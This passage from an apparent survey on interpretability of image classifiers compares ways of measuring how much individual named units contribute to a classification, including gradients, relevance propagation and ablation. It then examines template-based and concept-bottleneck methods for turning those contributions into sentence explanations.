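Removing the wheel unit lowers the bicycle score by more than 40% but doesn't change the answer, while removing the unnamed unit changes it to "motorbike". The explanation "this is a bicycle because it has two wheels" therefore includes the largest contribution to the bicycle score but leaves out the unit that determined the classification.

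There is also a mathematical reason to look at differences between classes. If someone added 0.5 to the wheel unit's weight for every class, all the scores for this photograph would rise by 1.5, so its probabilities would not change, and neither would those for any other image. The wheel unit's contribution to "bicycle" would rise from 2.7 to 4.2, but its share of the margin would still be 0.15. A contribution to a single score therefore depends partly on something that has no effect on the network's output probabilities.

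How much a unit contributed depends on which other class the chosen one is compared with. If the wheel unit's weight for "horse" is −0.5, the unit contributes (0.9 + 0.5) × 3.0 = 4.2 to the bicycle's margin over the horse. "Because it has two wheels" therefore explains well why the network didn't choose "horse", but not why it didn't choose "motorbike", since motorbikes also have two wheels. Hendricks and colleagues similarly asked that explanations of bird classifications mention features that distinguish the class. The class with the second-highest score is a sensible default for the comparison, because the network came closest to choosing it.

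### Gradients

Units in earlier layers affect the score only through the layers after them, so they have no single weight for "bicycle". One substitute is the gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if the unit's activation changed slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average it over all the positions in a unit's activation map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

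Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. The method works without changing the network, so it can also be used on designs such as VGG-16, which have several layers between the last activation maps and the scores.

In a pooling classifier, the averaged gradient gives back the ordinary weight. The score is the sum of $w_k^c A_{ij}^k$ over all units and positions, so its derivative with respect to any one $A_{ij}^k$ is $w_k^c$, and the average of identical numbers is the same number. (If the network averages each map instead of summing it, the result is $w_k^c/Z$, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

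The averaged gradient is therefore a kind of weight, and multiplying it by the activation gives a contribution. To draw heat maps, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply each activation map by its $\alpha_k^c$, add up the results and set negative totals to zero, which leaves the regions that support the class.

When they list concepts in words, however, they rank the units by $\alpha_k^c$ alone. For a picture that a VGG-16 classified as a bookstore, the units with the highest values had labels such as "book" and "shelf", and those with the lowest had labels such as "sky", "road", "water" and "car". It makes sense to associate the first group with bookstores and the second with their absence, but a unit can have a large gradient without being active. If the invented classifier had a bell unit with a bicycle weight of 1.5, that unit would come first in the list even for a bicycle without a bell.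 In a pooling classifier, the list for a given class would be identical for every photograph, because the weights don't change between photographs.

Selvaraju and colleagues also reverse the sign of the gradient to find regions that count against a class. In the bicycle photograph, this would highlight whatever region activated the engine unit. Removing that region would increase the classifier's confidence.

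### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the class score and divides it among the units of the last layer. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it, and continues like this down to the pixels. Under the basic rule, unit $i$ receives from unit $k$ in the next layer

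$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$. The fraction is the part of unit $k$'s input that came from unit $i$. A unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds.

For the last layer of the invented classifier, the rule gives the wheel unit 6.5 × 2.7/6.5 = 2.7, the same as weight times activation. Suppose the wheel unit's activation of 3.0 came from a rim unit, which added 2.0, and a spoke unit, which added 1.0. The rim unit then receives 1.8 of the 2.7, and the spoke unit 0.9.

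Nothing gets lost on the way, since the relevances in every layer add up to the class score:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = f(x)$$

Conservation is appealing in an explanation because it accounts for the whole score. But Bach and colleagues point out that it neither determines a unique set of relevances nor guarantees a meaningful one. As a counterexample, they divide the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the bicycle photograph, the absolute sizes add up to 7.3, so the engine unit would receive 6.5 × 0.4/7.3 ≈ 0.36. The relevances would still add up to 6.5, but the engine would count as evidence for a bicycle.

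The basic rule also produces very large relevances when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If two units contribute 10 and −9.9 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 100 and −99. The usual fix is to add a small number to the denominator, but relevance is then no longer exactly conserved.

Bach and colleagues traced relevance back to the pixels to make heat maps. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) stop at the hidden units and use each unit's relevance as a score for the concept it represents. They can also make a heat map for a single unit by blocking the relevance of all the other units in its layer before tracing it back to the pixels.

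They applied this to a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. An ordinary heat map highlighted mainly the bird's head, without showing whether its colour or its shape mattered. The separate maps linked the head to a unit for red spots and one for black eyes, and the body to two units for dots. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature. The unit for red spots also responded to a red stripe in the tail. The researchers named the units from their impression of example pictures, so the names are less reliable than the relevance scores.

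Achtibat and colleagues observe that the images that activate a unit most are not always those where it is most useful to the network. They therefore choose example images by how relevant the unit is to a particular class. This could give the wheel unit one set of examples for "bicycle" and another for "car". It would also help with naming, because a label based on these images describes what the unit detects when it affects that class.

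Researchers in other fields now use the method too. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses it to measure how relevant each filter of a DNA-reading network is to each cell type.

### Switching units off

Ablation sets a unit's output to zero and records what changes. It is the most direct test of whether a unit matters because, unlike the other measures, it intervenes in the network. Researchers also use it to repair networks. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, deleted units that respond to text, and some researchers use written explanations to choose which neurons to mask.

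In the last layer of a pooling classifier, all the measures give the same value. For example, switching off the wheel unit lowers the bicycle score by 2.7, and the unit's relevance and its gradient multiplied by its activation are also 2.7. The measures can give different values for units in earlier layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear.

A small example shows how. Suppose two units in an earlier layer, A and B, both detect wheels, and the later layers register only whether there is a wheel at all. They compute

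$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B) - \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1),$$

which equals $A + B$ up to a maximum of 1. On the photograph, A and B are both 1, so the result is 2 − 1 = 1, and this is the whole bicycle score.

| Measure | A | B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in score after ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The gradient is zero because the score has reached its maximum, so a slightly stronger or weaker response from A doesn't change it. Ablating A alone doesn't change the score either, because B is enough to keep it at its maximum. Relevance propagation gives each unit half, because A receives 1 through the first term and −0.5 through the second, and B receives the same.

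Ablating the units one at a time would suggest that wheels played no part in this classification, although they produced the entire score. Ablating A and B together reveals their effect, but this requires knowing which units belong together, because trying every combination in a layer of 512 units is impossible. Relevance propagation avoids this problem, but its result depends on the rule used to divide the score. A different rule that also conserves relevance could assign more of it to A than to B.

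The measures also differ in real networks. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heat maps with the effect of covering small patches of the image, which they treated as the reference for faithfulness. The rank correlation was 0.261 for the sharper version of their method and 0.168 for an older gradient method, so even the better agreement was weak. These results concern regions of the image, so they may not carry over to units.

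The result of ablation also depends on the replacement value, which need not be zero. If the wheel unit's average activation over all images is 0.4, replacing its activation of 3.0 with that average lowers the bicycle score by 0.9 × 2.6 = 2.34 instead of 2.7. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tried both replacements on networks trained on small images. Using the average did significantly more damage, even though it seems the more natural choice because it represents an ordinary image. One possible reason is that many units are inactive most of the time, so zero is a normal value for them and a constant low activation is not.

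### Do selective units matter?

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to question whether the units that are easiest to interpret matter at all. They measured how strongly each unit prefers a single class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for bicycles and 1 for all other classes has a selectivity of 0.5.

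Morcos and colleagues then switched off units one at a time and measured how much the network's overall error rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network for small photographs, more selective units tended to matter less (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers; the later layers showed no such relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, switching off selective units did no more harm than switching off others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may harm performance, and that studying them may be a misleading way to understand networks.

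If Morcos and colleagues were right, their finding would undermine explanations built from named units. However, their selectivity index measures a unit's preference for one class, not its response to a single concept. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and five of them contain wheels. A unit that responds equally to those five and to nothing else has a selectivity of only (1 − 4/9)/(1 + 4/9) ≈ 0.38. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to ten unrelated classes and to no others scores about 0.98. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test selectivity for features such as wheels.

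The other problem is that they averaged the drop in accuracy over all classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment and measured the drop for each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. In an AlexNet trained on objects, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most for three classes in which wheels are an important part.

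The two sets of results are compatible, because a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found that removing a unit had little effect on overall accuracy, and they confirmed that the unit's selectivity doesn't predict that effect. But removing a more selective unit lowered accuracy more in the class it affected most.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered the accuracy of some class by over ten percentage points. The largest of 365 changes will be big partly by chance, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, which lowered the accuracy of the worst-affected class by less. The classes most affected were also related to the concepts the units respond to. A simple model used a unit's IoU scores with all the concepts to predict which class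 would lose the most accuracy when the unit was removed. It was right in 38.67% of cases in networks it had not seen, compared with about 0.3% for random guesses among 365 classes.

They also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing units at random had almost no effect. So several units usually support a class, as one would expect if some of them have overlapping roles.

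Removing a unit can also raise a class's score or accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) examined a small digit classifier in which removing one hidden unit cut overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy for one of the ten classes by 5.7 points. Removing the engine unit likewise raises the bicycle score.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, also objected that ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to develop them. They trained networks with an added term that rewarded or penalised selectivity. One network lost only about 2% of its accuracy when they removed nearly all its selectivity, and increasing selectivity made networks worse. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they suggest that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers. *On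 the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, found that selectivity matters for learning early in training.

These results are important for understanding why networks learn what they do, but they matter less for explaining a particular classification. Perhaps a network could have learned to recognise bicycles without a wheel unit, but if it has one and uses it to classify an image, the explanation should mention it.

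### Twenty units for one class

Bau, Zhu and colleagues' *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (2020) has the clearest ablation results for named units. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene, and found that recognizing a class can depend almost entirely on 20 of those units.

In their main example, they tested how well the network could distinguish ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy. They removed units one at a time, and the four whose removal lowered accuracy the most had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

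| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 most important units, the network could hardly recognise ski resorts, but it classified scenes in general almost as well as before. With only those 20 units left in the layer, it still recognised ski resorts fairly well but classified other scenes poorly.

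This is much stronger evidence than a ranking by weight or gradient. The removals show that the network needs these units to recognize ski resorts, and the last row shows that they are nearly sufficient. The small number of units also makes short explanations more plausible, because someone explaining a ski resort classification has about 20 units to consider instead of 512. Twenty is still too many for a sentence, though, and the top four account for only part of the effect.

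Bau, Zhu and colleagues also found that the units important to the most classes tend to match human concepts best. This is encouraging because an explanation can only use units that have names. If most of the important units were unnamed, as in the bicycle example, the method would rarely produce a useful sentence.

In the same study, the researchers imperceptibly altered a picture of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The alteration weakened the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those for beds, people's heads and sofas. Over 1,000 such attacks, the units that changed most were again those most important to the true and false classes. One could therefore explain the altered picture's classification by saying that the network had detected a bed. This would describe the mistake faithfully, even though the picture contained no bed.

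*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* switched off groups of face-responsive units in another kind of network. The more strongly a category of images activated those units, the worse the network became at recognizing it (a correlation of −0.61). Switching off the face units in the first five layers also greatly weakened the sixth layer's response to faces, so part of a late unit's contribution comes from the earlier units that feed it.

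These accuracy figures describe whole classes, and a single photograph can be an exception. The snow unit may be essential for recognising most ski resorts but contribute nothing to classifying one photographed in summer. To explain how the network classified that photograph, one has to measure each unit's contribution on it.

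## Filling a sentence template with the strongest concepts

Once researchers have named the units and measured their contributions, a simple program can write the explanation. It ranks the concepts by their units' contributions and inserts the top few into a fixed sentence template. This produces the kind of sentence that Qi and colleagues described, "A is something because of B, C, and D", without people choosing the words. For the invented bicycle photograph, where the wheel and handlebar units contributed most among the named units, the program would write "This is a bicycle because it has wheels and handlebars".

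### A template for birds

In *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species. They used CUB-200-2011, a collection of nearly 12,000 pictures of 200 species, with five captions per picture. From the captions, they extracted 9,649 attributes, each an adjective and a noun, such as "orange beak".

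Guo and colleagues use the template "This is a {class name} because it has {attribute 1}, {attribute 2}, ...", with up to five attributes. For a picture of an eared grebe, the program filled in black crown, long neck, black head, red eye and white throat. They chose a template because using a second neural network to compose the sentences would make it less certain that the sentences reflect the classifier.

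To select the five attributes, the method first works out which attributes go with each filter $k$ in the last convolutional layer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that attribute $t$ describes the filter is

$$p(t \mid k) \propto p(t)\, p(k \mid t).$$

The prior $p(t)$ is TF-IDF, a text-search score that favours phrases frequent in one picture's captions but rare in the rest. "Orange beak" therefore counts for more than "small bird".

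The second factor needs a link between filters and words, and the training pictures provide it. Guo and colleagues assume that a filter's activation depends only on the picture, whichever of the picture's attributes one considers. This gives

$$p(k \mid t) = \sum_{x \in X_t} \sigma\bigl(F_k(x)\bigr),$$

where $X_t$ is the set of pictures whose captions mention the attribute, $F_k(x)$ is the filter's pooled activation, and $\sigma$ is a normalisation. In other words, the program adds up the filter's activation over all the pictures with "red eye" in their captions.

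To explain why the network assigned picture $x$ to class $c$, the program combines the filters:

$$p(t \mid x, c) = \sum_k p(t \mid k)\, \sigma\bigl(w_k^c F_k(x)\bigr)$$

The product $w_k^c F_k(x)$ is the filter's contribution to the class score. The method divides each contribution among the attributes in proportion to $p(t \mid k)$, then puts the five attributes with the highest totals into the sentence. "Red eye" was one of the five for the grebe because the filters that contributed most to that class also tend to be active on pictures whose captions mention red eyes.

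Guo and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the assumption about captions. If a filter is active on a bird's head, attributes of the wings and feet get as much credit as attributes of the head. They rely on the large number of pictures to correct this, since yellow heads appear with many kinds of wings. However, a large number of pictures can't separate attributes that nearly always occur together.

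The formula also seems to favour common attributes, because it adds up activations instead of averaging them. Suppose a filter has an activation of 0.9 on 50 pictures with yellow heads and 0.2 on 1,000 pictures with black wings. The sums are 45 and 200, so black wings score higher. The prior gives rarer phrases more weight, usually by multiplying each sum by the logarithm of the total number of pictures divided by the number that show the attribute. With 6,000 training pictures, this changes the scores to about 215 and 358, so black wings still score higher. An average would favour yellow heads. A normalisation that suppresses weak activations could solve this, but the paper doesn't specify one.

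Four of the six example sentences in the paper mention a black crown. This is correct for the grebe and two other birds, but the fourth is a great grey shrike, which has a grey crown and a black mask through the eye.

### Do the filters disambiguate one another?

A filter may respond to both blue heads and black heads. Guo and colleagues argue that other filters resolve the ambiguity through an "explain-away" mechanism. If a second filter responds to blue heads but not black ones, a blue head is likely when both filters are active, and a black head is more likely when only the first is.

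The formula uses evidence from active filters but not from inactive ones. Suppose filter 1 gives blue head and black head 0.5 each, and filter 2 gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If both filters contribute equally, blue head gets (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65. If only filter 1 is active, the formula uses only filter 1's values, so the two concepts tie at 0.5.

To account for a filter being inactive, a calculation would have to include how often each filter is active for each colour. Suppose blue and black heads are equally common, filter 1 is active on all of them, and filter 2 is active on 80% of the blue heads and 20% of the black ones.

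| Active filters | "Blue head", by the formula | "Blue head", using both filters' states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 1 only | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The formula's estimates are too conservative when both filters are active, because it averages their evidence instead of combining it. When filter 2 is inactive, the formula doesn't indicate that the head is probably black.

If $\sigma$ is a softmax, the normalisation would give some weight even to a filter that contributes nothing, because $e^0 = 1$. With contributions of 2 and 0, filter 2 would have a weight of 0.12, and blue head would rise to 0.54 although the blue-head filter contributed nothing.

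In a real network with many filters, another active filter may well respond more strongly to black heads and break the tie. Only active filters can resolve ambiguity in this way.

### How accurate are the bird sentences?

Guo and colleagues tested the link between filters and attributes by using it to find attributes in pictures. For "red crown", they weighted each filter's activation map by $p(t \mid k)$, added up the maps, and checked whether the highest point was near the bird's crown. For the 50 most common attributes, the highest point was within a tenth of the bird's size from the correct body part in 12.2% of cases, compared with 3.1% for random points and 8.5% when every attribute used the same filter weights. At three tenths of the bird's size, the figures were 60.9%, 28.3% and 47.5%. Knowing the attribute therefore helps, but much of the success comes from the maps being active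 on the bird, whatever the attribute.

A second test is more informative about the sentences. For each of the same 50 attributes, they compared the pictures whose explanations mentioned it with the pictures whose captions did. The explanations mentioned the attribute for 30.9% of the pictures that had it in their captions, and left it out for 92.9% of those that didn't. They also report an "accuracy" of 27.9%, which is presumably precision, since accuracy in the usual sense would have to lie between the other two figures. If so, only 28% of the attribute mentions in the explanations were matched by the pictures' captions.

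That is still better than chance, since we can infer from the three figures that a typical attribute appears in the captions of roughly 8% of the pictures. Captions also omit many true attributes, so the sentences' actual accuracy is higher than 28%. But a bird may not have every attribute in its explanation.

A faithful explanation can include an attribute that the bird lacks. When the network mistook a blurry seaside sparrow for a blue grosbeak, the explanation listed a blue head. Guo and colleagues think the poor image quality activated filters for blue heads and crowns. If they are right, the explanation described the network's mistake correctly. They also compared the explanations with human captions. The similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.415 for correctly classified pictures and 0.381 for misclassified ones. This comparison doesn't test faithfulness, because a faithful explanation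 of a mistake should often differ from a caption.

Another mistake shows a problem with stopping at five attributes. The network classified a tree sparrow as a chipping sparrow, and the program wrote an explanation for each species. Both mentioned a white breast, a short beak and a brown and red crown. The only differences were "black throat" for the tree sparrow and "long tail" for the chipping sparrow. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network wrongly treats a long tail as distinctive. However, "long tail" could have been sixth on the tree sparrow's list, with nearly the same score. Subtracting one species' score from the other's for every attribute and ranking the differences would settle this, and Guo and colleagues suggest doing so when someone asks why the network preferred one class to another.

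### Concepts that count against a class

In the journal version of their Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues explained the classifications of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, taking their words from Network Dissection instead of captions. Each explanation consists of the names of the five units with the highest average gradients, which support the class, and the five with the lowest, which count against it. For the bookstore, "sky" was among the names that counted against the class.

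The lists can help explain mistakes. The network classified one picture as a rope bridge although it contained no rope, and the top concepts included "water" and "bridge". For a waterfall, they included "water" and "stratified". "Stratified" is a texture, so it doesn't fit "because it has …". A program using Network Dissection's labels would need different wording for each category of concept, such as "it has wheels" for a part and "it has a stratified texture" for a texture.

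Concepts that count against a class are harder to put into words. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues take a strongly negative gradient to mean that the concept's absence raises the score, which suggests wording such as "this is a bookstore because it has books and no sky". But a gradient doesn't show whether the unit was active. If sky is visible through the shop's window, the sky unit may be active and lowering the score, and "no sky" would be false. The program would have to check the unit's activation before writing "no".

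An inactive sky unit adds nothing to the score, so it is not obvious why the absence of sky should count as a reason. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a classifier in which a concept's absence can raise the score. A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each concept on a list, then calculates the class scores from those concept scores alone. In this version, the program shifts and rescales each concept's score so that its average over the training images is 0. A concept that is weaker than average gets a negative value, which becomes a positive contribution when multiplied by a negative weight. The concept then appears in the explanation with the word "NOT". For a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" was the strongest reason, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also raised the score.

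The choice of zero point can change whether a unit counts for or against a class. The invented engine unit, with an activation of 0.5 and a bicycle weight of −0.8, lowered the bicycle score by 0.4. But if its average activation over the training images is 1.5, then it raises the score by −0.8 × (0.5 − 1.5) = 0.8 compared with an average image, and the explanation could include "NOT engine". Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the photograph with an image that doesn't activate the unit, and the second compares it with an average image. A sentence that mentions an absence should therefore make the comparison clear, for instance "it has less of an engine than most of the pictures", although such reasons can sound odd.

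### Going from importances to attributes

Another way to find the words is to learn to translate gradients directly into attributes. In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) wanted a network to recognise species for which it had descriptions but no training pictures. For the species that did have pictures, they calculated each unit's average gradient, which they call its importance, and learned a linear mapping from the species' attributes to these importances. The mapping predicts which units should matter for a new species from its description, and the method adjusts the new class's weights until those units do.

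To explain a classification, they learned the mapping in the opposite direction. If $\alpha_k^c$ is the importance of unit $k$ for class $c$, attribute $t$ gets the score

$$s_t = \sum_k V_{tk}\, \alpha_k^c,$$

where $V_{tk}$ is a learned weight. The attributes with the highest scores form the explanation. For a yellow-headed blackbird, they included a yellow throat and black wings. The mapping also names the units. Setting one importance to 1 and the rest to 0 leaves only that unit's weights, and the attribute with the largest weight becomes its name.

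This has the same form as Guo and colleagues' sum, with learned weights in place of $p(t \mid k)$. These weights can be negative, so a unit can count against an attribute. But the method uses importances without multiplying them by activations, so an inactive unit can influence the explanation as much as an active one.

In tests of a VGG-16 on birds, the explanations recovered 83.9% of the attributes people had recorded for the pictures. This figure measures how well the explanations describe the birds, but it doesn't measure whether they are faithful to the network. It also depends on how many attributes each explanation lists, since listing all 312 would recover 100%, and Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't report that number.

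The mapping could score well even if the network used none of the attributes. In a VGG-16 trained on animals, the importances had an average rank correlation of 0.817 between images of the same class and only 0.076 between images of different classes. The importances therefore nearly identify the class, so the mapping could learn to recognise the species from them and return its usual attributes.

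For species without training pictures, high recovery is also partly built in. The method set the weights for those species so that the importances would match the description, and the reverse mapping then recovers that description. Such an explanation reflects how the classifier was made, but it isn't independent evidence of what the classifier uses.

The correlation of 0.817 also means that explanations vary little between images of one class. If a hedge hid a bicycle's wheels, the importances would probably be much the same as for any other bicycle, and the explanation could still mention wheels. Hendricks and colleagues would say this is closer to a definition of the class than an explanation of the image.

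### Choosing concepts with a knowledge graph

A list of strong concepts can leave out what a reader most wants to know. *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (Guan, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bedroom that a network classified as a utility room. The units detected an armchair, a floor and a wall, but the useful explanation is that they did not detect the bed.

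A program needs information about what a bedroom should contain to detect that something is missing. Guan and colleagues use ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts about how concepts relate. For each scene, they make a broad list of the concepts that ConceptNet connects with the scene and that also occur in labelled pictures of it. A narrower list keeps only the concepts that occur in a large share of those pictures. They set the required share so that no two scenes have the same list.

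They then compute a consistency score, which is the share of the listed concepts that the units detected in one picture. For example, a bedroom list has bed, cabinet, armchair, floor, wall, nightstand and lamp, and an invented utility room list has floor, wall, washing machine and sink. If the units detected an armchair, a floor and a wall, the bedroom scores 3/7 ≈ 0.43 and the utility room scores 2/4 = 0.5, so the picture's classification as a utility room makes sense.

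For misclassified pictures, the predicted scene should score higher than the true one. For a ResNet-18, it did so in 78% of cases with the broad lists, 50% with the narrow lists, and 43% with each scene's ten most frequent concepts. Ties count as failures, which makes short lists look worse. For a given true scene, the units also detected slightly more of the narrow list in correctly classified pictures (49.6%) than in misclassified ones (44.1%). The lists thus carry some information about the network's decisions, but the differences are too small to rely on for a single picture.

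The method can also identify helpful and harmful units. Guan and colleagues gave each unit a point for each detected concept on the scene's list and subtracted a point for each one not on it. Switching off the units with the highest scores lowered accuracy, while switching off the 20 with the lowest scores raised it by about 1.3%. This test is better evidence than the consistency scores because it changes the network itself.

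They also report a much larger gain, from 53.0% accuracy for the network alone to 67.1% for a separate classifier that received the network's hidden activations and the consistency scores. But calculating those scores requires people to have outlined objects in the picture itself, because the program matches each unit's active region with labelled objects. The separate classifier therefore had information about the picture's contents that the network lacked, which could account for much of the gain.

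The method counts a concept as detected only if the concept is outlined in the picture, so an explanation will never include a washing machine in a bedroom that doesn't have one. But it also can't show that a unit for washing machines responded to something else. Going further and allowing only concepts from the scene's list into the sentence would make explanations more plausible but less faithful, because it would remove reasons such as the source tag in the horse pictures.

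### Duplicate names and missing names

Multiple units often have the same name. *CE-FAM* (2025) describes an earlier method that found several "fish" neurons with similar active regions for one picture. A template that simply listed the strongest units would produce "because it has fish, fish and fish".

The program should add up the contributions of units with the same name before ranking them, not just delete the repeats. Suppose three wheel units contribute 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a handlebar unit contributes 1.2. If the units are ranked separately, the handlebar comes first, even though the wheel units together contribute 2.4, twice as much. *CE-FAM* avoids this problem by connecting each concept to several neurons from the start. When a ResNet-50 classified a picture of an indigo bunting as a goldfinch, CE-FAM's explanation pointed to "yellow", and masking the yellow regions corrected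 the classification.

Merging near-synonyms such as "armchair" and "chair" requires deciding which words are close enough. Guan and colleagues grouped concepts by their positions in ConceptNet and let one concept stand for each group. Depending on the settings, this raised the units' IoU by 17% to 26%, with the best result at 168 groups. If they grouped all 1,105 concepts in the data, those groups average six or seven concepts each, so a typical group must include more than synonyms. Some of the gain may come from merged concepts covering larger regions, which overlap more easily. Broader concepts are more likely to be correct but explain less. For example, "furniture" is a weaker reason for "bedroom" than "bed" is.

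Merging can also change what a sentence means. Guo and colleagues combine adjectives that go with the same noun, apparently after choosing the five attributes. The sentence for a groove-billed ani, for example, has a "thick and pointy and black beak", which uses three of the five places. For a parakeet auklet, the program wrote "black and red crown". The bird has a black crown and a reddish bill, but no red on its crown. "Black crown" and "red crown" were separate entries in a ranking of possible attributes, and joining them with "and" implies that both are true.

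Units without names cause the opposite problem: the explanation can leave out an important reason. In their Grad-CAM explanations, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues accepted a name only if its IoU exceeded 0.05, to keep out unreliable labels. In a picture that the network classified as an elevator door, the heat map highlighted a door, but the explanation didn't mention one because the units that detect doors had not passed the threshold. Lowering the threshold would recover some missing names but also let in more wrong ones. It would be more honest to keep the threshold and add a clause to the template, such as "and because of patterns that have no name". In the bicycle photograph, these patterns account for about a quarter of the positive contributions.

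The method of Guo and colleagues gives every filter a probability for every attribute, so every filter is linked to some words. But a filter that responds to something the captions never mention, such as blur, still adds to the scores of whatever attributes the pictures it responds to happen to have.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) describes several units together instead of naming each one. The method picks the six units that contribute most to the prediction and generates an image that strongly activates all six. It then converts the classifier's response to this image into CLIP's format and retrieves the three phrases that match it best. A ResNet-50 assigned 92% of these images to the same class as the original photographs, so the six units capture much of what the network associates with the class. A vision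 transformer did so for only 11% of the images, but this rose to 99% when a sparse autoencoder supplied the units.

The phrases are less convincing than the pictures. Language and vision-language models generate 130 candidate phrases for each predicted class, so nearly any of them will suit it. For a picture of a bee-eater, the phrases selected for two transformers concerned pair bonding and mating displays, which a classifier could at most infer from the presence of two birds. On a standard measure of how well a text fits an image, the phrases selected for the ResNet-50 averaged 0.227, compared with 0.205 for phrases chosen at random from the same candidates.

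The method can also write an explanation for a class that the network did not predict. When the network classified a water snake as a stick insect, the method gave "slender antennae" for the predicted class and "slithering through vegetation" for the correct one. Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the network mistook twigs in the background for an insect's limbs.

### How many reasons to give

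Explanations commonly list five reasons, mostly to keep the sentence short. *VLG-CBM* (2024) tested whether five are enough in concept bottleneck models that classify birds, by keeping only the five largest concept weights for each class. This changed a large portion of the predictions in three earlier models, so a list of five would have left out part of the reason for many classifications. The test slightly underrates five-reason explanations of single images, because the concepts with the largest weights for a class may not be the ones that contribute most on a given image.

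The usual way of displaying contributions can hide how much an explanation leaves out. In *CBX-Bench*, a study of how people judge such explanations, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) ranked concepts by weight times activation, kept the top five, and rescaled their contributions to add up to 1. If the five concepts had supplied only a third of the score, readers would see the same percentages as if they had supplied all of it. Dividing each contribution by the total of all positive contributions would avoid this.

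One can also train a classifier to use fewer concepts. *VLG-CBM* limits each class to about five concepts on average, and *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also controls the number of contributing concepts to keep explanations short. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) let the number vary between images. Their classifier adds concepts in a fixed order and stops when its confidence in one class is high enough, so it uses fewer concepts for easy images than for hard ones. A sentence can then list every concept the classifier used, or at least a much larger share of them.

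However, these are new classifiers, and explaining one does not explain the network someone already has. For an existing pooling classifier, a program could add reasons in order of contribution, largest first, until those reasons alone produce the same answer. For the bicycle photograph, wheels and handlebars would be enough, with a score of 4.35 for "bicycle" and 4.05 for "motorbike". Reasons can pass this check while barely favouring the chosen class, so the sentence should also include how much of the margin they account for.

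Readers often disagree about which list is best. Karadag and colleagues had three people compare each of 900 pairs of explanations. All three agreed on only 31.4% of the pairs, and 12.1% had no majority. Language models later took over the judging, with instructions to favour varied concepts over redundant ones, which is another reason to merge duplicates. But a varied list can be less faithful to the network. If a network recognises bicycles almost entirely by their wheels, the accurate sentence gives only that reason, and filling the other four places would make weak contributions look as important as the wheels.

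## Explanations written by a language model

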